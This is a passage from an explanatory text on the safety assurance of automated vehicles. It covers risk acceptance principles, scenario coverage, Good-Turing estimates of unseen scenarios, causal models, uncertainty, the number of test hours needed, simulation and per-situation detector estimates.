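With the sensor, the shuttle is as safe as the minibus, so it also meets GAMAB. ALARP could still require more if another cheap improvement existed. If the town had never had a minibus, GAMAB could not be applied. Burton and McDermid therefore consider GAMAB a possible basis for automated driving only where data about the comparator exist.

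The MEM result in the table is an average, so it doesn't show whether some people face much more risk than others. Suppose a third of the shuttle's risk falls on 50 children who board at one stop on a bend. Each child faces a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, twenty times the limit. An assessor who applied MEM to the most exposed people would reject the shuttle. An assessor who applied GAMAB, which concerns total risk, would accept the same arrangement once the shuttle's total matched the minibus's.

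Koopman and Widen raise this objection to positive risk balance. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They consider a positive balance necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to show also that they have not transferred risk to vulnerable groups and that the computer does not drive negligently. They admit that the school bus case is extreme, but it shows that "safer than a human driver" leaves out something most people would insist on.

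Whether an automated vehicle is judged safe enough can also depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey which found that people might tolerate automated vehicles that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the Turnpike, the safest road. A company whose vehicles drove mostly on roads like the Turnpike could compare them with the state average and claim much of the four- to fivefold improvement, even if they drove no better than the people around them.

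Differences in equipment can also mislead an assessor, a problem Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. In their example, automated vehicles have 10 per cent fewer fatal crashes than the general fleet, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. Switching on the computer driver makes the same vehicle more dangerous, but the crashes prevented by the braking system hide the added risk. The result is a positive balance if the assessor compares the automated vehicles with the general fleet, but not if the assessor compares the computer driver with a human driver in the same vehicle.

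Disagreement between these principles need not mean low confidence in the specification, because a body such as a town council could quickly choose one. Confidence is low when nobody with the authority to choose has done so, or when the chosen baseline needs data that nobody has. Burton and McDermid also expect that conditions in the operating domain vary too much for a single figure, and that the industry will need standard risk criteria for individual scenarios. Setting these criteria requires a list of scenarios and a way to judge how much is missing from it.

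### Coverage of the operating domain

A simple way to measure completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and calculate the share the developer has data for. Four road types, three kinds of weather and two light conditions give 24 cells. If the test drives include 18 of them, coverage is 75 per cent. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reviews variants that count complete scenarios, single moments within them, distinct sequences of manoeuvres or the values of parameters such as speed.

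Such a percentage is useful for finding known gaps, for example that nobody has yet driven on a rural road in fog. But the developer defines the cells. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that measures based on predefined tags rely heavily on expert knowledge and cannot detect scenarios outside the tags. Uber's engineers could have reached 100 per cent on a grid that had no cell for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

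A saturation curve plots the number of different scenario types observed against the amount of driving. It rises steeply at first and flattens as new types become rare. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) reports such curves for 113,767 segments of simulated driving, classified by features such as oncoming traffic and crossing pedestrians. With only a small group of features, all but one of the possible classes had appeared after about 59,000 segments, a coverage of 97 per cent. With the full set of features, 3,702 possible classes never appeared, too many to analyse in detail.

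So the same drives were nearly complete or very incomplete, depending on how detailed the classification was. Some of the 3,702 classes may be combinations that hardly ever occur. Overtaking alone appeared in only 0.25 per cent of the segments, and any class that combines it with several other features will be rarer still. A simulator also contains only the behaviour its programmers put in, so its curve may flatten sooner than the curve for a real street.

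### Estimating the chance of something new

Neither measure gives the number an approval authority would most like to have, which is how often the vehicle will meet a type of scenario that nobody has recorded. Statisticians have a surprisingly simple estimate for this, the Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Linguists use it for words and grammatical structures that are missing from their samples. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* states its central formula as

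r* = (r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ

Nᵣ is the number of types that occur exactly r times in the sample, and r* is the adjusted count for each such type. Dividing r* by the sample size N gives the type's estimated probability. For a type that nobody has seen, r is zero and the adjusted count is N₁/N₀. The number of unseen types, N₀, is usually unknown, but it cancels out when the probabilities of all unseen types are added together:

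chance that the next instance is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 scenario instances, and 50 of them belong to types that occurred only once. The chance that the next instance is of an unseen type is then about 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent. This is because 50 of the 10,000 instances would have been of a new type to someone who had seen only the other 9,999, while the remaining 9,950 would have been of a type already seen.

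At half a per cent, a car that meets one scenario instance a minute will meet something new every 200 minutes on average, and a fleet of 100 such cars will do so about 30 times an hour at first. The estimate does not distinguish between harmless novelties and fatal ones, or give the number of unseen types. The half per cent could consist of 5,000 types that each occur once in a million instances, in which case the developer would have to record many more instances to find most of them.

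The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the instances into types. The counts below are invented, except for the two extremes, which follow from the definitions.

| How the developer divides the same 10,000 instances | Types seen once | Estimated chance that the next type is new |
|---|---|---|
| A single type, "driving" | 0 | 0% |
| By manoeuvre and type of road | 50 | 0.5% |
| By manoeuvre, road, weather, light and speed | 1,200 | 12% |
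| By the exact position and speed of every vehicle | 10,000 | 100% |

An applicant could thus obtain almost any figure by choosing suitable categories. Ideally, two instances would share a type only if the vehicle handles both safely or handles neither safely. Which instances belong together would then depend on the vehicle, as in Poddey and colleagues' validation triangle. For a camera at dusk, a pedestrian in a grey coat and one in a red coat may be different scenarios, although they are the same scenario for a human driver. An authority that wants to compare applicants would have to prescribe the categories and accept that they will fit some vehicles badly.

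The method also assumes that the next instance comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose a company starts renting out electric scooters in the city after the developer has finished recording, and scooters of a kind missing from the data soon appear in one instance out of 50. The true chance of meeting an unseen type rises to about 2.5 per cent, but the estimate stays at 0.5 per cent because the developer calculated it from the earlier recordings.

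Related instances cause a subtler error. If software cuts one strange set of roadworks into three consecutive instances, the type has a count of three and no longer contributes to N₁, although the car met it only once. This makes the estimate too low. Counting each drive or each location once would reduce this error but leave a much smaller sample.

Burton and Herd draw on the economist Sheila Dow to argue that one can measure a probability only if one knows both the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. Good-Turing estimation partly relaxes the first requirement, because it estimates the total probability of unseen outcomes without anyone having to name them. It still depends on the second, so an estimate for a street that keeps changing needs an expiry date.

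### Results from highway data

Roßberg and colleagues made a related calculation with real traffic. They cut highD, a public set of drone recordings from German highways, into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles each. They used 9,841 scenarios for training and 4,217 for testing. A neural network sorted the scenarios into categories by the vehicles' positions and speeds. The team trained the network three times, and the resulting versions used 64, 128 and 253 categories.

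Roßberg and colleagues estimated how much data would be enough by adapting a method that Hauer and colleagues had published in 2019, based on the coupon collector's problem. A child who collects picture cards from cereal packets needs many packets to complete the set, and the number depends largely on the rarest card. Roßberg and colleagues assumed that one further category existed with a given frequency, then simulated random draws until every category, including the assumed one, had come up at least once. The table gives the number of scenarios that was enough in 95 per cent of the runs.

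| Frequency of the imagined category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

By this standard, if there are 64 categories, the 9,841 training scenarios are more than enough to rule out a missing category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. If there are 128, they are only about a third of what is needed.

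Most of the table follows from the rule of thumb that about 3/p observations give a 95 per cent chance of seeing something with frequency p at least once. For the three rows, this gives 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 observations. The jump in the top row, from 3,853 to 29,986, suggests that the rarest of the 128 categories had a frequency of about 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a single member in a training set of 9,841. The types seen only once, which determine the Good-Turing estimate, seem to account for this result too.

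Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of categories doesn't affect how many scenarios are needed. With artificial data, they needed 2,991 scenarios for 15 categories and 3,001 for 45. Roßberg and colleagues found that the number of categories does matter, and attribute the difference to the many rare categories in their own data. The two results are compatible if the number of categories matters only when some are about as rare as the imagined category. Real traffic probably contains many categories that rare, so the newer result is safer to rely on.

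The exact figures are less trustworthy. The team would have needed trillions of simulation runs to reach the precision they wanted, so they ran 100,000 and call the results approximations. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane appear about equally often. This helps to train a network, but most cars on a real highway stay in their lane most of the time, so the category frequencies in the calculation differ from those on the road.

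A more serious limitation is that the network puts each scenario into the nearest existing category, however far away that is. It receives only positions and speeds, so it cannot detect a mattress on the road and classifies a car swerving round it as changing lanes. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic review, notes more generally that coverage from clustering is only as complete as the features that describe the scenarios. The highway result therefore bounds how often an unrecorded pattern of vehicle movement may occur, but does not cover other events on a highway.

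The team also did not find a reliable way to choose the number of categories. Finer categories described the traffic more accurately but did not improve the network's predictions of whether a vehicle would change lane. A developer who needs to declare a data set complete has an incentive to choose few categories. An authority could reduce this incentive by asking for results at several levels of detail, which is how the team reported its own.

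### Causal models and completeness

Counting types does not explain why any of them is dangerous. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, propose extensions to conventional safety assurance, including causal models to support claims of completeness. They say that together these extensions may partly reduce the gaps in assurance. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, and present it as a way to close the semantic gap.

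A structural causal model consists of variables and arrows between them. Each arrow represents a claim that one variable directly influences another, and each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables pointing to it, plus chance. Such a model can be used to work out what would happen if someone deliberately changed a variable. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that assurance needs this information and that models built only to predict do not usually provide it.

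A hypothetical shuttle illustrates the difference. Its camera misses 3 per cent of pedestrians when the sun is low, in the early morning and late afternoon, and 1 per cent at midday. Traffic has no effect on the camera. The shuttle meets half of its pedestrians in each period, but traffic is dense for 80 per cent of the low-sun encounters and 20 per cent of the midday ones. The logs will therefore show miss rates of 2.6 per cent in dense traffic and 1.4 per cent in light traffic.

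A developer who knows only these two rates might move the shuttle to a quiet parallel street, keep the timetable and expect 1.4 per cent. The rate would be 2 per cent, the same as before the move, because the sun is just as low there. In the notation of causal inference,

P(miss | dense traffic) = 2.6%, but P(miss | do(dense traffic)) = 2%

where "do" means that someone sets the traffic instead of merely observing it. As *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) explains, conditional probabilities alone do not determine causal effects. The developer also needs the arrows, which here lead from the time of day to both the sun and the traffic.

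The model is attractive because it lets a developer list causes instead of combinations. Ten conditions that are each present or absent form 1,024 combinations, more than anyone will examine. If the model represents fog, low sun and grey clothing as all impairing detection by lowering image contrast, the developer can write one requirement about contrast. That requirement would also apply to smoke from a barbecue, which nobody had thought of. Reviewers can also take each variable in turn and ask what else might influence it, a more specific question than a list of scenarios invites.

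Heyn (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, takes a similar approach outside road traffic, using a procedure that derives requirements for data and models from engineers' prior knowledge. The demonstration on an industrial fault detection system suggests that the approach is not specific to cars.

A causal model can omit a variable, just as a list can omit a scenario. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee and colleagues (2023) built a probabilistic network that links triggering conditions to missed detections, and they concede that it may remain incomplete even after repeated revision. In their hypothetical case, engineers add traffic density to the network, which then satisfies the experts and meets its numerical benchmark, but the real influence could still be a third variable that nobody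 included. In the shuttle example, that variable is the sun, yet a model with an arrow from traffic to missed pedestrians would reproduce the logs perfectly.

The requirement about contrast has the same weakness. It covers barbecue smoke because smoke acts through a variable already in the model. It would not cover a pedestrian who appears in perfect contrast but whom the network might fail to recognise because she is carrying a ladder. How much a causal model contributes to completeness therefore depends on whether its developers have found the ways the system can fail. This is easier for a braking system than for a neural network because engineers understand the physics of braking.

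A causal model does seem better than a list in how it can be proved wrong. The shuttle's developer could use the model to predict the rate of missed pedestrians on the quiet street before moving the shuttle there. If the model with the arrow from traffic predicts that the camera will miss 1.4 per cent of pedestrians and it misses 2 per cent, the model lacks something, even though nobody yet knows what. A correct prediction on one street would not show that the model will be right on the next.

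Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples of hazard analysis and the derivation of safety requirements. The examples show that engineers can express such an analysis as a causal model, but not that doing so helps them overlook less. An authority could test this by giving two teams the same vehicle and ODD and withholding from both a set of triggering conditions already known from operation. Only one team would build a causal model, and the authority would count how many of the withheld conditions each team found.

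## Technical uncertainty and the limits of testing

Developers who had found every triggering condition would still need to know how often their system fails when one occurs. That depends on what Burton and McDermid call inherent technical uncertainty, the unpredictability of the technology's performance. A camera sees less in heavy rain, a neural network may treat two nearly identical images differently, and brakes grip better at some stops than at others. Testing can measure some kinds of unpredictability very well but can barely measure others.

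### Random variation, gaps in a model and ignorance

Repeated laser measurements of the distance to the same wall differ by a few centimetres, however well engineers understand the sensor. Engineers call this random variation aleatoric uncertainty. More measurements describe it more exactly but do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a gap in a model, such as a friction coefficient that the developer knows only roughly, and better measurements can reduce it. Ontological uncertainty arises when the model's users do not know that something is missing, so they have no reason to measure it. Burton and McDermid hold that only measures from outside the system can correct this.

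One source can cause more than one kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) point out that weather causes aleatoric uncertainty because it varies, and epistemic uncertainty if developers have modelled it badly or tested the system too little in it.

All three kinds can affect each step from sensing to action. The table uses an invented shuttle approaching a pedestrian on a wet autumn evening.

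| Step | Random variation | Gap in a model | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Distance readings scatter by a few centimetres | Engineers measured the sensor's range in rain and only estimated it for sleet | A new road paint produces false echoes |
| Interpretation | The pedestrian drops out of single frames because of image noise | The training data contain few people with umbrellas | A costume shop opens on the route |
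| Decision | The pedestrian may wait or step out | The software uses a rough value for how fast people run | Teenagers learn that the shuttle always stops and start jumping in front of it |
| Action | Braking force varies slightly between stops | Engineers know the grip on wet leaves only approximately | A workshop fits brake pads that fade when hot |

The last column can only contain things that someone has thought of, so its entries stand for others that nobody has.

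Errors at one step carry over to the next. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). On clean asphalt it brakes at 6 m/s² and stops within 8.3 metres, but on wet leaves it brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 12.5 metres. If the pedestrian drops out of the image for 0.3 seconds, the shuttle travels another 3 metres before it brakes, and an error in the measured distance can add half a metre more. It therefore needs between 8.3 and 16 metres to stop. A developer who knows these ranges can make the shuttle brake 16 metres away from the pedestrian, but cannot add a margin for an effect of the brake pads that they don't know about.

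Burton and McDermid warn that accumulated uncertainty can also cause sudden changes of behaviour. If the shuttle treats an object as a pedestrian only when the detector's score exceeds 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 makes it drive on instead of braking.

### Grading the uncertainty of one detector

A probability is only as good as the evidence behind it, and that evidence is also open to doubt. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd order these doubts using the first four levels of a hierarchy by Sheila Dow. Numbers become less useful at higher levels.

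A real detector helps to show what the levels mean. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested YOLOv12, a neural network that marks objects in camera images, on 10,000 images from the public driving dataset BDD100K. The network found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in its test data, which gives a recall (the share of people found) of 65.3 per cent. The right-hand column below is an illustration that neither paper contains.

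| Level | What is uncertain | For this detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome itself, because the world is partly random | It may find one person and miss the next in a similar scene |
| 2 | How strongly the data support a claim, often shown as a confidence interval | Recall lies between about 64.7 and 65.9 per cent, if the outcomes are independent |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Only 22 of the people appear in fog at dawn or dusk |
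| 4 | Whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes | Weather and time of day may not be the conditions that matter most |

Burton and Herd combine the levels with four grades of severity from Bradley and Drechsler. Under certainty, the assessor knows everything relevant about the system. Under mild uncertainty, the assessor can make a precise judgement, such as a correct probability. Under severe uncertainty, the assessor can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and under ignorance, none at all.

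For this detector, uncertainty seems mild at the first two levels. It is severe at level 3 for fog and at least severe at level 4. Burton and Herd would have high confidence in a safety argument only if uncertainty were mild at all four levels, so this detector would fall short even though its overall recall seems to be known to within a percentage point. That margin is doubtful because the 24,650 outcomes are not independent. The images contain more than two people each on average, and whatever hides one person may hide others in the same image.

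Burton and Herd apply the scale to pedestrian recognition. They find that developers can define a pedestrian only in words, which leaves severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance at level 4. One remedy they suggest is having the car detect every obstacle, human or not. Developers then no longer have to define a pedestrian, but a car that cannot tell a child from a plastic bag may brake hard for both. They also consider software that flags images unlike the training data. Developers struggle to show that this software works because they would first have to define which images are normal, and because abnormal images are rare.

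The scale does not define the boundary between mild and severe uncertainty, so two assessors could disagree about whether 22 people in fog are enough for a precise judgement. But both would have to discuss the fog, which they could overlook if they relied on the figure of 65.3 per cent.

### What a test measures

Tests deal well with levels 1 and 2, since repeated trials show how much outcomes vary and support a confidence interval. They do less for the higher levels. Burton and Herd explain why by separating the failure rate in a test from the one in operation:

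rate in the test = failures / number of test inputs

rate in operation = Σᵢ P(i) × F(i)

Here i runs over all the inputs the system may meet in its operating domain, P(i) is the probability of meeting input i, and F(i) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The failure rates in the test and on the road agree if each kind of input is equally common in both. For automated driving, nobody can know P(i) exactly, and Burton and Herd call the resulting difference between the two rates the assurance gap. A larger test of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the gap.

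### Thirty million hours without an event

Very low target rates cause trouble even if P(i) is known. Suppose a vehicle must cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ events per hour, or one in ten million hours, and the developer wants to demonstrate this by driving. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

The developer wants a test that a vehicle worse than the target would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting λ to 10⁻⁷ gives

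e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 3.0 × 10⁷ hours

A hundred vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years to complete this test, and a thousand would need almost three and a half. If a single event occurs during the test, the vehicle fails it. The developer could instead plan from the start for a longer test that permits one event.

| Confidence | Hours with no events | Hours with at most one event |
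|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 95% | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| 99% | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁷ |

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 contains the same formula for a test without events. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in its worked example at 67 per cent and write that 99 per cent would require 4.6 times the distance, but that factor corresponds to a starting level of 63 per cent.

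The 95 per cent confidence level means that a vehicle less safe than the target would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a vehicle that has passed has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. Vehicles safer than the target would also often fail the test. One that is twice as safe would fail 78 per cent of the time, and one that is ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four.

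There is no agreement on how much test driving is enough. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much test driving as today's assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road throughout. They add that applying the ISO 21448 calculation in the same way to higher levels of automation would require an infeasible amount of driving.

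### Which event the target counts

Burton and McDermid describe the European figure of 10⁻⁷ as a rate of hazardous events. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria for residual risk. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer must consider accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. This point does not prescribe a number or a type of event.

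The size of the figure suggests that it should count deaths. The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one in three million hours at an average of 30 mph. A limit of one death in ten million hours would therefore make automated vehicles three or four times as safe. A limit of one *hazardous event* in ten million hours would be much stricter, because most hazardous events kill nobody.

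Betschinske and colleagues show how to convert one kind of rate into the other:

accepted rate of hazardous behaviour = accepted rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity))

P(exposure) is the probability that the behaviour happens in circumstances where it can do harm. P(no control) is the probability that nobody can then prevent the harm, and P(severity) is the probability that the harm reaches the degree in question.

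A shuttle might sometimes make an emergency stop for no reason. If another vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, its driver fails to avoid a crash in one of ten such cases, and one crash in a hundred is fatal, then one false stop in 10,000 is fatal. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour therefore permits 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ false stops per hour, or one per thousand hours. The developer can test for this rate in 3,000 hours, instead of the 30 million needed to test for the death rate directly.

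The saving depends entirely on three probabilities that a test of the shuttle does not measure. If the driver behind fails to react in three cases out of ten instead of one, the shuttle is allowed only a third as many false stops. The formula also treats the three probabilities as exact. Betschinske and colleagues cite another objection by Putze and others, that an automated vehicle influences the situations it gets into. For example, drivers who know that the shuttle brakes without warning may keep a greater distance or overtake it more often.

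### What breaks the calculation

The figure of 30 million hours applies only if the vehicle stays the same. If the developer updates the software every six weeks and treats each version as a new vehicle, it needs about 30,000 vehicles on the road day and night to finish testing one version before the next update. To count hours from earlier versions, it would have to argue that the changes do not matter. Betschinske and colleagues caution that small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly.

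Test conditions can also differ from those in service. Suppose a vehicle kills someone on average once every 100,000 hours in fog and never in clear weather, and will spend 2 per cent of its time in fog. Its overall rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the limit. If it is tested only in clear weather, it will pass however long the test lasts.

Events may not be independent either. A faulty map update could send 500 vehicles the wrong way down the same street on one morning. A test that did not include such an update would greatly underestimate the event rate, and the large number of test hours would make the estimate look reliable.

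Developers can unintentionally weaken a statistical test by extending it after a failure. Suppose a team sees one event in 30 million hours and, instead of failing the vehicle, drives on to 47 million hours, where the table permits one event. A vehicle exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and does so 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Further extensions would raise this figure. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require developers who use this test method to start a new test after a failure.

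### Roads, proving grounds and simulators

A road test also gives the tester little control. Testers may not send a child into traffic to see whether the car stops, so they have to wait for such a situation and cannot ensure that it ends safely. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it does not log the failure, so someone has to find it with additional sensors or by reviewing the recordings. Testers cannot repeat the situation either. If the car brakes late at a crossing on Monday and in good time on Tuesday, after an update, the improvement may be due to the update or to better light.

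A proving ground partly solves the problem of testing rare events, because testers can send a dummy into the car's path as often as they like. Betschinske and colleagues value it for this purpose but consider its surroundings much simpler than real traffic. Scenes with several moving actors are hard to coordinate, and testers cannot reproduce the same weather for each run.

In a simulator, testers can repeat a scene exactly and change only the height of the sun. They know where every pedestrian is, so they can tell whenever the system fails to detect one, and they can run thousands of scenes at once without endangering anyone. But the results apply to a simulated car on simulated streets. Betschinske and colleagues report that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough to replace road tests completely, and that small inaccuracies can significantly affect the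 results.

A developer who relies on simulation has to show that the simulator is credible. Under the European regulation, the form that accompanies an application has entries for a credibility assessment and for the uncertainty of the results, and it lists a simulation handbook as an annex.

A simulator can match the average result of road tests and still be wrong about particular conditions. Suppose it predicts that a camera will miss 1 per cent of pedestrians both by day and at night, and on the road the camera misses 1 per cent overall. If five sixths of the real pedestrians appear by day, the camera could be missing 0.2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 5 per cent at night. For a bus that runs at night, the predicted miss rate would then be only a fifth of the real one. The developer should compare simulated and real results separately for the conditions in which the simulator has to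 replace road tests, using scenes that nobody used to tune the simulator.

Simulations are hardest to check against real recordings in the situations where they would be most useful. Developers simulate a child running out from behind a van in sleet because they have hardly any recordings of it, which also leaves them little to check the simulation against. They can check its parts, such as how sleet affects the camera and how far the car slides, but they still have to assume that the parts work together as they would on a real street.

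Many developers also replay recordings from earlier drives through new software. This avoids the need for new drives as long as the sensors stay the same, but a different camera, or the same camera in a different position, may record the scene differently. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release in which a company claimed to convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but they found no published method. Recorded road users also cannot react to what the new software does. If it brakes earlier than the old software did, a recorded cyclist still moves exactly as in the original drive.

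### Ways to need fewer hours

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing road testing, using an automatic emergency braking system as their example. They rated each approach by four criteria: whether its effect can be calculated, what threatens its validity, what is missing before developers can use it, and how much developers need to know about the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective. Every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could replace road testing completely.

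The approaches they consider particularly important to research use events that come before a failure. An emergency braking system brakes for no reason only if it has first wrongly predicted a collision. If false predictions are common and few of them lead to braking, a developer can estimate two quantities and multiply them:

rate of false braking = rate of false predictions × P(braking | false prediction)

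A developer needs fewer hours of driving to count common events. If the developer establishes each factor with 97.5 per cent confidence, their product holds with at least 95 per cent confidence. The conditional probability is harder to establish because estimating it from the same test drives requires more driving. Recordings from an older vehicle could help, but the developer would have to show that false predictions arise in the same way in both vehicles, and there is no established method for showing this.

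Extreme value analysis can estimate how often cars collide from how close they come to colliding, much as hydrologists estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from records of smaller floods. When Åsljung and colleagues used it, their estimates agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than a test that waits for crashes, but they depended heavily on how the team measured closeness. The method seems best suited to a car that detects an obstacle but reacts late. A car that keeps a safe distance from everything it detects may have few near misses on record before it hits something it has not detected.

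The choice of statistical method can also reduce the hours required. In a Bayesian calculation, the developer starts with a prior, a distribution expressing their belief about the failure rate before testing. A flat prior, which favours no rate over another, leads to the same 30 million hours. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, reduces this to about 19 million without any new evidence about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until the industry agrees on how to justify another. They also examined sequential tests, which allow a developer to check the data continuously and stop early. At 99 per cent confidence, such a test can require fewer hours than the ordinary minimum only if the developer accepts that even some vehicles better than required will fail the test more than 92 per cent of the time. The main advantage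 of sequential tests is that the developer does not have to start again after every event.

Redundant sensors can also help. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and do so independently, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. A developer could then test each sensor against the much easier one-in-a-thousand target. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, such as heavy spray, both miss about 11 obstacles in a million. The developer therefore also has to show that the sensors fail independently, which requires detailed knowledge of both.

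Scenario-based testing assesses a vehicle in selected situations instead of over a long test distance. De Gelder and colleagues multiply how often each scenario occurs per hour by the probability that a simulated vehicle fails in it, then add up the results. An assessor can compare the resulting failure rate with a target, but weaknesses in the simulator or the list of scenarios make the rate less reliable. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how completely the scenarios must cover the operating domain.

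### Performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp wanted to know where a component fails as well as how often. Their method, CUBICS, divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. Data for these estimates can come from a vehicle in "shadow mode", where the component processes data from real traffic without controlling anything.

Herd and colleagues express each estimate in subjective logic, a form of probability that shows separately how much evidence is missing. With their usual settings, the calculation is simple:

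estimated recall = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (found + missed + 2)

With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. Both formulas give the results for the detector described above.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
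| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the same calculation gives a 95 per cent range for recall of roughly 10 to 44 per cent. A sample of 22 people is therefore enough to suspect that the detector does worse in these conditions, although the evidence is weaker than it looks if several of them appeared in the same few images. The problem barely affects overall recall, which would rise only from 65.32 to 65.36 per cent if the developer excluded fog at dawn and dusk from the operating domain.

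Separate estimates also help when a vehicle moves to a new place. If a fifth of the pedestrians in a coastal town appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest in clear daylight, an assessor could calculate an expected recall of 57 per cent before the vehicle arrived. CUBICS makes a similar calculation with the observed frequencies of the situations and includes their uncertainty in the result. For people, the overall estimate stays at 65.3 per cent, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large as when all the data are pooled. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty is 15 to 25 times as large.

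The team first checked the method on artificial data with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates approached the failure rates the team had set, but remained less certain for rare situations. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The simulated component always knew which situation it was in, but a real car may not. If a failure occurs when the car is 80 per cent sure that it is raining, CUBICS assigns 0.8 of the failure to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

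When the team deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose, and even a small share of wrong labels had a visible effect. The estimate for fog also ranged from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on whether the starting assumption was pessimistic or optimistic, while the estimate for clear days barely changed. There was even less data on trucks in fog at night, with only one example, which the detector missed. CUBICS gives a recall of 33 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than concluding from one truck that the detector never finds any.

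None of these figures is an accident rate. The detector's misses include distant and mostly hidden people, and Herd and colleagues count these misses the same as a missed pedestrian directly in front of the car. The detector also receives many successive images of most people. If each image had an independent 35 per cent chance of a miss, the detector would miss a person in five images in a row only 0.5 per cent of the time. But a person in dark clothing at night may be just as hard to detect in the fifth image as in the first, so the true figure could be much higher.

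The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the test data, so most of the estimates would be little more than the starting assumption. CUBICS also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and never discounts old results. If a developer keeps adding data after a software update, the estimated uncertainty will therefore shrink even if the update has made the detector worse.

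## Understanding behaviour and analysing incidents

The ability to understand behaviour, the third of Burton and McDermid's five dimensions, concerns why failures happen, which a failure rate does not explain. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. To improve it, a developer would have to know whether the fog, the low light or something else caused the misses.

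If two systems fail equally often, the one whose failures nobody understands leaves more uncertainty. Suppose two shuttles have each failed to stop for a pedestrian three times in 30,000 hours. Engineers can explain only the first shuttle's failures, which all happened because a bus shelter's glass wall reflected sunlight into the camera. They add a second camera and stage 300 approaches to the shelter in the same light, without a failure. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the shuttle now fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such approaches.

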